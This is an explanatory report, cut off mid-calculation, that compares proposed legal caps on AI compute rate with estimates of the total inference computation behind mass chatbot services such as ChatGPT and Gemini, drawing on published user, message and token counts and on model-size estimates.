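# How the total inference compute of mass chatbot services compares with proposed caps on AI compute rate

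## What do proposals to cap the rate of AI computation say?

A cap on compute rate is a proposed legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may perform each second. Its advocates want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. They favour limiting computation because governments can measure computing hardware more easily than they can measure intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposed such a cap in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) without specifying its level. An expanded version of the essay, *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), gave the best-known figure, 10^20 operations per second. No country has adopted this limit.

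OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each run one family of models for about a billion people. Whether they exceed a cap on the rate of computation depends on which computations a regulator adds together. That depends on what each proposal restricts, which may be a model, a cluster of chips or a whole data centre.

### Units of computation

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and its rate is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A machine that runs at 10^20 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, performs 10^27 FLOP. Lawyers often count whole-number (integer) arithmetic too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the common measure as "integer or floating-point operations".

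Developers use computation in two phases. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data. Aguirre cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, and 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words.

Chips can perform more operations per second when they represent each number with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. Nvidia rates its H100, the usual reference chip for AI hardware, at about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16 bits and about 1.98 × 10^15 with 8. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of hardware with the capacity of one H100.

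These ratings describe peak capacity. A chip in service has a lower achieved rate because it spends part of its time waiting for memory, other chips or customer requests. An H100 that averages 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s of 16-bit model arithmetic runs at about a fifth of its peak. A service would therefore reach a cap on peak capacity with far fewer chips than it would need to reach an equal cap on the achieved rate.

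### Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s

Under the 2025 plan, every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems would impose two hard limits. The first would cap the total computation that goes into any model output, including training, starting at 10^27 FLOP. The second would cap the "compute rate of AI model outputs", starting at 10^20 FLOP/s. The total limit would restrict a system that works slowly for a very long time, which a rate limit alone would allow. A system running at exactly 10^20 FLOP/s on a single output would reach the total limit in under four months, even if its training had used no computation.

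Reporting would begin far below these limits. Companies would report the computation they use to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach cryptographically attested figures to each output. A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would write the counting rules. These requirements would apply to those who create, provide or host models, but not, according to a footnote, to end users.

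The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* describe how enforcement could work. Any cluster of chips with high-speed interconnections that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", who receives data on the cluster's activity and can refuse further computation. The highest of five risk tiers covers any model that exceeds either 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference, and training or deploying such a model would stay prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap. Developers could also avoid the plan's strictest liability rules by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which would be 10^19 FLOP/s or less for inference.

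Aguirre's essay applies the 10^20 limit to slightly different things in different passages. The list of provisions applies it to a model's output, and the risk tiers apply it to the model itself. Elsewhere, Aguirre refers to an AI system made up of connected neural networks and other software. These three are nearly equivalent for a laboratory that runs one system on one cluster, but they differ for a service that runs many copies of one model in many buildings. In that case, what the limit covers depends on the appendixes' formal definition, which divides the computation behind the next output by the time taken to produce it.

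An international agency could lower both limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them once developers can offer near-provable guarantees of safety.

Aguirre proposes limiting computation because inspectors can measure and verify it, whereas he thinks a worldwide limit on the capabilities of complex, unpredictable software looks virtually impossible to write. He calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but sees a cap on it as a hard backstop behind liability law and safety licensing. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and difficult to produce. One firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and one firm, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. The chips can also carry controls, such as a fixed list of other chips to which they may connect,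 or a licence that expires after a set number of operations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also argues that large clusters and data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

In the 2023 essay, Aguirre separately argues for limiting speed because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that operates dramatically faster than they do. He therefore estimated how much computation it takes to process text at human pace. This argument could lead to a different number from the proxy argument, since it concerns how quickly a system acts rather than how capable it is.

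Aguirre considers a compute limit a blunt tool that, unless set quite low, will probably not prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Liability and licensing would have to deal with such systems, while the caps are meant to block a runaway to superintelligence. He also expects a large AI industry to survive, with smaller models still needing huge amounts of specialised hardware for training and inference. Reading the 10^20 limit as a ban on every popular chatbot would conflict with that purpose, even if the wording permits it.

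A fixed cap would become less effective over time, because faster chips let smaller clusters reach a given rate and better algorithms get more capability from it. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. It is uncertain whether the most capable AI systems follow the same trend. If they did, a cap would have to fall tenfold every two and a half years to keep capability constant, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025 would have to fall to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s by December 2026.

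The proposed cap has already risen sharply since 2023, when Aguirre wrote it as an unspecified "M petaFLOP/s" for inference on a given neural network. He used 10 petaFLOP/s, or 10^16 FLOP/s, as an illustration, which is about thirty times the speed of the RTX 4090, then the top consumer graphics card. He suggested that hardware could enforce the limit through a minimum time interval between successive computations. The 2025 figure is ten thousand times higher and leaves room for a very large data centre, whereas the 2023 figure would have restrained roughly a single server of AI chips.

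### Lower thresholds in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through international agreements. Four specify compute thresholds, and only two forbid anything on the basis of processing speed: Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors. For *A Narrow Path*, Koopmanschap and Barten list a "strict" threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s, above which the activity is illegal, and a "regulated" threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s, above which it requires a licence. They also class Aguirre's 10^18 FLOP/s as a licensing threshold, which fits the governor's permissions for clusters better than it fits the reporting duty for models.

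*A Narrow Path* has the same broad aim as Aguirre's essay. It proposes national rules to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then international institutions to maintain those rules, and then research on AI that stays under human control. Aguirre endorses the plan but considers it more centralised than his own because it would route all frontier development through one international body. Koopmanschap and Barten report the plan's two computation speeds but don't specify whether they apply to a model, a cluster or a data centre. This matters because, if the lower figure applies to hardware, any operator with about a hundred H100s would need a licence.

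ControlAI, the campaign group that published *A Narrow Path*, does not consider hardware restrictions sufficient on their own. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, it argues that policies that do not directly target superintelligence will predictably fail, and uses a domestic ban on new data centres as its example. It prefers a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country restrains itself alone. A rate cap in a single country would face a similar objection, and Aguirre accepts that companies can generally get around a local prohibition by relocating.

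The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI, proposes a different kind of threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would check whether the chips run existing models or train new ones. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

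This plan is much stricter than Aguirre's on training, with a ceiling a thousand times lower, but it may be more lenient on chatbots. The threshold of 16 determines which chips must be in a monitored building but doesn't limit how fast they may compute there. Scher and colleagues intend people to keep using current AI, so a service could in principle answer questions for a billion users on approved models, with no cap on its total rate of computation. It could not keep replacing those models with ones from larger training runs.

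*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the idea that governments could require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computation to serving outside customers. A minimum of 100 per cent would essentially stop frontier development, because companies would have to leave idle any computing capacity they didn't use for customers. Companies might prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. The requirement would still allow companies to use their chips for a mass chatbot service, whereas a cap on total inference would restrict that use.

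None of these thresholds comes from a calculation of where danger begins. Scher and colleagues choose low numbers because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its numerical thresholds as a "best guess". Aguirre also calls his numbers starting points.

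### Government thresholds

The figure of 10^20 operations per second appeared in US policy before Aguirre used it as a cap. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, the order set reporting requirements for single data centres with 100-gigabit-per-second networking and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same networking and capacity figures.

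The order's trigger used the same number as Aguirre's cap but otherwise had little in common with it. It required information but did not prohibit anything. It was based on theoretical maximum capacity, so idle chips counted as much as busy ones, while Aguirre's limit applies to the computation that goes into outputs. It also applied to each data centre separately. Fenwick points out that new methods of distributed training, such as Google's DiPaCo, might let developers train frontier models without any cluster large enough to trigger such a rule. A chatbot service is even easier to spread across data centres, because separate copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging data.

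The thresholds that governments apply today concern training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared three regimes and found no obligation in any of them that depends on inference. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. The revoked US order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The United Kingdom's emerging code for frontier AI uses comparable benchmarks but has no statutory force. The US order also had a data-centre trigger, but it was based on hardware capacity and attached no duty to running a model.

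Critics see a loophole in training thresholds, because developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, with more reasoning steps or repeated attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses ten thousand times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The smaller model falls below both the European and the former American threshold. One remedy in the paper is a second, lower training threshold for models whose later training equips them to benefit from heavy inference. This would still base regulation on training. A limit on operation, such as Aguirre's, addresses the loophole more directly, but it has to distinguish one system computing intensively on a hard problem from a million small conversations happening at once.

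Enforcement against cooperative companies looks feasible. Ansari reviewed twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and judged that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. One author made the ratings, and a second rater checked seven of them. None of the twenty was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models.

### The thresholds in chips

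The table below converts each speed into a number of H100s at peak capacity, using Nvidia's ratings of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits. Scher and colleagues give their threshold as a number of chips, so the table converts it into FLOP/s.

| Threshold | Origin | Applies to | Effect | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre, 2025 | Outputs of an AI model or system | Prohibition | 101,000 | 50,500 |
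| 10^20 operations/s | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Peak capacity of a single data centre | Reporting | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Unspecified in their list | Prohibition | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre, 2025 | Models; interconnected clusters | Reporting for models; permission for clusters | 1,010 | 505 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Unspecified in their list | Licence | 101 | 51 |
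| 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s (16 bits) or 3.2 × 10^16 (8 bits) | Scher and colleagues | Chips in one place | Prohibition outside monitored facilities | 16 | 16 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | Aguirre, 2023 (illustration) | One neural network | Prohibition | 10 | 5 |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, so 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits corresponds to roughly 100 megawatts. Satellites stop reliably finding data centres below about 10 megawatts, although that estimate rests on a single open-source analysis. The prohibition at 10^19 FLOP/s is therefore almost exactly at the limit of what an outside observer can detect. Aguirre's reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to a one-megawatt site whose cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and a cluster of a hundred H100s fits in a 12-metre container. Chatbot companies do not hide their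 data centres, but under a treaty between rivals, outsiders could hope to check only the higher limits without entering the building.

The number format alone makes the two right-hand columns differ by a factor of two, and newer chips widen the gap. A footnote in *Keep the Future Human* equates 10^18 FLOP/s, "very roughly", with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That implies 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, which is its speed at 16 bits, and 10^16 per B200. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 4.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 9 × 10^15 at 4 bits, excluding the techniques for skipping zeros that double some advertised figures. The footnote therefore appears to count the H100 at 16 bits and the B200 at 4. Reaching the same threshold takes about 1,010 H100s or 440 B200s if both chips are counted at 16 bits, and about 505 or 220 if both are counted at 8 bits.

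In the 2023 essay, Aguirre adopted 16-bit operations as his standard and called for conversion factors between formats. The 2025 version leaves the counting rules to a standards body, and those rules would determine whether some clusters exceed the cap. A cluster of 30,000 B200s performs at most about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is below the cap, and about 1.35 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits, which is above it.

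## How much are the largest chatbot services used?

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in autumn 2026, and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. To compare these services with a cap on FLOP/s, we also need to know how much text their models process, but the published figures for this are less complete. Google processed about 1.2 billion tokens a second in May 2026, but this total covers the whole company, including Search and business customers. OpenAI has published token counts for the models it offers to developers, but these counts exclude ChatGPT.

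### Users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". According to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), Adam Fry, who leads the company's consumer products, gave the same number for ChatGPT on 2 November and said the service had added 200 million users in two months. Most of that growth apparently came in September, since Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) still put the number at "more than one billion" on 8 September.

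The 1.2 billion may not all be ChatGPT users. The first billion, which OpenAI announced in July, also included users of Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*. Codex and ChatGPT Work had just over 35 million weekly users in September, or about 3 per cent of the total, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). Including them makes little difference to the number of people but could make a large difference to the number of tokens, because an agent that writes software for an hour processes far more text than a chatbot that answers one question.

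ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to keynote figures recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million in March, when it announced a $122 billion funding round. In its usage research, the company counts people as active if they have sent a message in the previous seven days (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026).

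Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The earnings presentation specifies monthly active users, and the number was up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Gemini's weekly audience must be smaller, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once in four weeks. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Google has not said how many people use Gemini each day, though Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that daily users had tripled in a year.

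Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps. Rijo cites figures from the measurement firm Comscore for US prompts to seven assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT received 50 per cent, Gemini 30 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude and four others the remaining 20 per cent combined. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error.

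### Messages

The best-documented count of ChatGPT messages is from mid-2025, when users sent about 2.5 billion a day, or 29,000 a second. It comes from an analysis by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, which UNU summarises in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Feedough, a site that compiles statistics, gives 3 billion a day across all OpenAI products for August 2025. OpenAI's 2026 usage reports give relative growth but no new total.

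ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, who sent an average of 25 messages each a week. At that rate, 1.2 billion weekly users would send 30 billion messages a week, or about 4.3 billion a day and 50,000 a second.

The average may have changed since then. OpenAI found that people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, so longer-standing users would raise the average, while the hundreds of millions of people who joined more recently would lower it. The finding comes from a sample of accounts opened since October 2025 and excludes people who sent nothing in their first 28 days.

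Image generation offers a rough check on the estimate of 4.3 billion messages a day. According to remarks by Fry reported by the research firm Sacra, ChatGPT users were making 1.5 billion images a week, or about 210 million a day, by November 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that multimedia requests made up 7.8 per cent of messages from individual accounts in the second quarter. If each multimedia message produced one image, those figures would imply about 2.7 billion messages a day. Requests to analyse or find media also count as multimedia but produce no images, which would raise the total, while messages that produce several images would lower it. The 4.3 billion estimate fits this evidence, though so would a somewhat different number.

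Gemini's message count is much less certain. Google said in October 2025 that queries to the app had tripled in a quarter, but did not give the total. If Comscore's US shares applied worldwide, Gemini would receive 60 per cent as many messages as ChatGPT, or about 2.6 billion a day. OpenAI said in March that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next-largest AI app. If that app was Gemini and messages followed the same ratio, Gemini would receive about 700 million messages a day. Gemini was growing quickly between March and June, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. Visits are also only a rough guide to messages.

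### Google's token counts

Google has published the largest series of token counts. It processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, 1.3 quadrillion (1.3 × 10^15) in October 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a nearly sevenfold increase in a year. The October count covers Google's AI products and programming interfaces, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*.

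An application programming interface (API) lets another company's software send text to a model and receive its output. Google reports API use separately, in tokens per minute. According to figures that Rijo collected, this grew from 7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 22 billion in the second and nearly 32 billion in the third. At 32 billion a minute, the APIs alone process about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, which is more than the whole company processed a year earlier.

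These tokens come mostly from businesses. Google described the 7 billion as "direct API use by our customers", and according to Pichai, nearly 500 of those customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026. That is an average of at least 32,000 tokens a second for each customer.

Subtracting API use from Google's total gives an upper limit for the Gemini app. In May 2026 the APIs were processing 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 270 to 370 million a second. If Google's total of 1.2 billion a second includes them, its own products processed the remaining 850 to 950 million. The Gemini app probably processed much less than that, because Google's other products also use the models heavily. AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, has more than a billion monthly users. Google also shows AI summaries above ordinary search results, uses AI to answer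 questions about YouTube videos and builds Gemini into Workspace, its office software. It does not publish separate token counts for these products.

Google's total has probably risen since May, when API use made up 22 to 30 per cent of it. If that share was the same in the third quarter, Google was processing 4.7 to 6.4 quadrillion tokens a month, or 1.8 to 2.4 billion a second. This is an extrapolation, and business use may have grown faster than the rest.

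### What counts as a token

Answering a short question can involve thousands of tokens. The input tokens include the question, the company's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any attached documents or search results. The output tokens include the reply and, for a reasoning model, the working it writes beforehand, most of which the user never sees.

Input can also be counted more than once. An agent that takes fifty steps to fix a program may send the model the same 20,000 tokens of code at every step, which adds up to a million input tokens. Providers usually store and reuse the results of processing such text (caching), so a repeated token needs very little new arithmetic. If Google's total includes cached input at full weight, it overstates its models' computation.

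Models also convert images, audio and video into tokens. Google's total probably includes these tokens, according to The Decoder, but Google doesn't list them separately. Its headline figure also doesn't separate input from output, or visible replies from hidden reasoning.

### Criticism of the headline figure

The Decoder argues that Google's figure mostly measures computing effort and poorly reflects real usage or practical value. Its main evidence is the spread of reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it, according to tests by Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* reports that Google's monthly total more than doubled between May and June 2025, to 980 trillion tokens. The number of people using Google's AI is unlikely to have doubled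 in a single month.

Later figures also suggest that use per person has grown faster than the number of users. Between October 2025 and May 2026 the total grew about two and a half times, while the Gemini app's monthly users rose by less than half. But some of the growth came from new users the app's count doesn't include, because Google expanded AI Mode in Search worldwide in October 2025.

The Decoder also contrasts the total with Google's estimate that a typical text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours. That estimate leaves out heavier work such as analysing documents, generating images and running agents. Estimating the service's computation from this figure and the number of prompts would therefore give too low a result, perhaps by a lot.

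Token counts measure effort, which is an advantage when comparing usage with a compute cap. A cap like Aguirre's restricts computation whether or not anyone benefits from it, and hidden reasoning uses a chip's time just as a visible reply does. A more serious problem is that a large model performs many more operations per token than a small one. Rijo notes that since 9 October free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they could use before. Google's total is still useful as a measure of the company's overall load and its growth, and as an upper bound for any single product.

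### OpenAI and ByteDance

The OpenAI figures below are for its API and do not measure ChatGPT use. According to Willison, the API processed 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion in March 2026. Google's API traffic doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and similar growth at OpenAI would have brought its count to about 30 billion a minute, or 500 million a second.

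OpenAI's widely reported statement that Codex accounts for 99.8 per cent of weekly output tokens "across the company", as quoted by TechRepublic, probably describes the tokens that OpenAI's own employees generate at work. If it included customers, ChatGPT and everything else would produce only 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's output. But 3 billion ChatGPT replies a day, at an assumed 500 tokens each, would come to 1.5 trillion tokens. For that to be 0.2 per cent, OpenAI would have to generate 750 trillion tokens a day, about seven times Google's daily total in May 2026, which counts both input and output.

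ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reported that its Doubao models handled more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025. That is about 1.5 quadrillion a month, slightly more than Google's total two months earlier. Like Google's, ByteDance's total includes usage from a popular chatbot, the company's other products and its cloud customers.

### Usage per second

The table converts these counts into rates, using an average month of 2.63 million seconds. The rates are averages over a day or longer. Demand varies with the time of day, so a service could stay below a cap on average and still exceed it at its busiest hour.

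| What is counted | Date | Published count | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products and APIs | May 2025 | 480 trillion tokens a month | 180 million tokens |
| Google, all products and APIs | June 2025 | 980 trillion tokens a month | 370 million tokens |
| Google, all products and APIs | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month | 490 million tokens |
| Google, all products and APIs | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | 1.2 billion tokens |
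| Google's model APIs | Third quarter 2025 | 7 billion tokens a minute | 120 million tokens |
| Google's model APIs | Third quarter 2026 | Nearly 32 billion tokens a minute | 530 million tokens |
| OpenAI's APIs | March 2026 | More than 15 billion tokens a minute | 250 million tokens |
| ByteDance's Doubao models, all uses | December 2025 | More than 50 trillion tokens a day | 580 million tokens |
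| ChatGPT messages | Mid-2025 | 2.5 billion a day | 29,000 messages |
| ChatGPT messages | Autumn 2026 | Undisclosed; estimate of 4.3 billion a day | 50,000 messages |
| ChatGPT images | November 2026 | 1.5 billion a week | 2,500 images |
| Gemini app messages | 2026 | Undisclosed; estimate of 0.7 to 2.6 billion a day | 8,000 to 30,000 messages |
| ChatGPT tokens | 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Gemini app tokens | May 2026 | Undisclosed | At most 850 to 950 million tokens |

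ChatGPT's token rate depends on how many tokens its models process per message, counting the input, hidden reasoning and the reply. At 50,000 messages a second, an average of 2,000 tokens per message would give 100 million tokens a second, and an average of 10,000 would give 500 million. ChatGPT would need to average about 24,000 tokens per message to match Google's total for May 2026.

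## How many operations per second do the token counts imply?

Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second imply an achieved rate of roughly 2 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Generating ChatGPT's text probably takes between 2 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Both ranges are wide mainly because neither Google nor OpenAI discloses the size of its models, which largely determines the arithmetic per token.

### Operations per token

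A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight it uses by a value computed from the text and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore performs about 200 billion operations per token, whether the chip stores each weight in 16 bits or in 4. The research institute Epoch AI applies this rule to single messages in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) and to the world's newest AI chips in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

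The rule counts only active parameters because most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses a small part of the model for each token. Many of the model's layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts. A router scores how well the token matches each expert and sends it to the best few. This lets a developer store more knowledge in a model without adding arithmetic to every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a version in which some experts are shared and process every token, and a fixed formula based on the token's identity assigns experts in the first several layers.

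Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, sends each token to 16 of its 896 routed experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That is under 2 per cent of the experts. The active share of all parameters is higher, at nearly 4 per cent, because every token also uses the parts of the model outside the routed experts.

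### Attention over long inputs

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. In a standard design, this adds:

attention FLOP per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

The context is all the text the model takes as input. Each layer makes several comparisons in parallel, called heads. Each head matches tokens using lists of d_k numbers and passes information between them using lists of d_v numbers. The number of attention operations per token grows in proportion to the length of the context, so the number needed to read a document grows with the square of its length.

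Attention adds little arithmetic for ordinary requests. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with 32 billion active parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. Epoch's timings for an 8,000-token input imply that attention adds about a fifth to the arithmetic on weights. By the same formula, attention at 128,000 tokens would take more than three times as much arithmetic as the weights. This somewhat overstates the arithmetic needed to read a document, because the average token has only half the document before it.

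Newer models have reduced this computation. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention whose total computation rises only in proportion to length, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. For closed models, Epoch AI measured the delay before the first word of a reply, using prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. The delay grew almost in proportion to length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but faster for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In the curve fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol, the quadratic term makes up about 8 per cent of the length-dependent delay at 100,000 tokens and 43 per cent at 850,000. Delay is only indirect evidence of the number of operations, but these results suggest that attention adds little computation for chatbot messages of a few thousand tokens.

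### Reading, writing and reusing text

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to generate its reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous one. Input and output tokens still take a similar number of operations each. For Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of context, Epoch AI's figures imply that an output token takes about one and a half times as many operations as an input token.

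Reading and writing speeds differ far more, because of the time it takes to fetch the model's weights from memory. To write one token for each user, the chips have to fetch the model's trillion weights, about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. When the model reads, one fetch serves thousands of tokens. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a rack with 100 users reads 800,000 input tokens in about 0.1 seconds and then takes about 0.9 seconds to write 100,000 output tokens. Writing is about 70 times slower per token, and most of the extra time is spent moving data.

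Providers can speed up text generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. Wrong predictions take computation but aren't included in token counts, so the rule somewhat understates the computation used for output.

Caching has the opposite effect. As a model reads, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which later tokens need for attention. If the provider stores them, it doesn't need to run the same text through the weights again when the conversation continues. The only arithmetic left for the stored text is new tokens' attention to it. Epoch AI reports that for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million cached input tokens, compared with $6.25 for new input that it stores for reuse and $25 for output. These prices reflect the saving, but they also cover memory and profit,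 so the saving in arithmetic may be larger than the price gap.

### How many parameters are active?

Developers publish the sizes of open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version R1, the best-known open models of early 2025, activate 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2.6, from 2026, activates 32 billion of about a trillion, and Kimi K3 activates 104 billion of 2.8 trillion. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* notes that active parameters cluster between about 10 and 40 billion in a sample of 37 mixture-of-experts models, well below Kimi K3's count.

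OpenAI and Google do not publish these numbers for their main models, so the figures below are estimates. For GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters. It took the high end of its estimate of total parameters, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter were active. The result is higher than Epoch AI's best guess.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the size of newer models from how accurately they answer questions about obscure facts. A model has to store a fact such as the founding year of a minor museum, because it cannot work it out by reasoning, so the number of such facts it gets right indicates how many parameters it has. Li put 1,400 questions to 93 open-weight models of known size, fitted a line relating accuracy to size, and used the line to estimate the size of closed models. The estimates were about 4.7 trillion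 parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (90 per cent range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and about 3 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.9 to 9.6 trillion).

These numbers are fragile. An earlier version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* re-analysed that version with a corrected scoring rule and without 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, and got about 1.5 trillion, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. It presents the new figure mainly as evidence that the method is unreliable for models like GPT-5.5.

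The method also measures total parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model stores facts across all its experts. If GPT-5.5 activates the same share of its parameters as the DeepSeek and Kimi models, a total of 1.5 to 4.7 trillion would mean that roughly 50 to 260 billion are active.

Prices give a separate clue to how many active parameters GPT-5.5 has. It costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half its price as gross profit while Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. If running cost were proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 120 billion.

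Some guesses for the largest models are much higher. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests perhaps 800 billion active parameters for the leading models that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in 2026. This assumes about one parameter in eight is active, as was reportedly the case for GPT-4. Another commenter asks why closed models would still activate such a large share when open ones activate about one in thirty.

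Mass services use smaller models for some of their users. Google limits free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, its lightest option, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is probably smaller than Kimi K2.6. An average of 10 or 20 billion active parameters is therefore plausible for a service that mostly uses small models, and 100 billion for one that sends most of its traffic to a flagship.

### Google's tokens

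The achieved rate is Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second, its average for May 2026, multiplied by twice the average number of active parameters:

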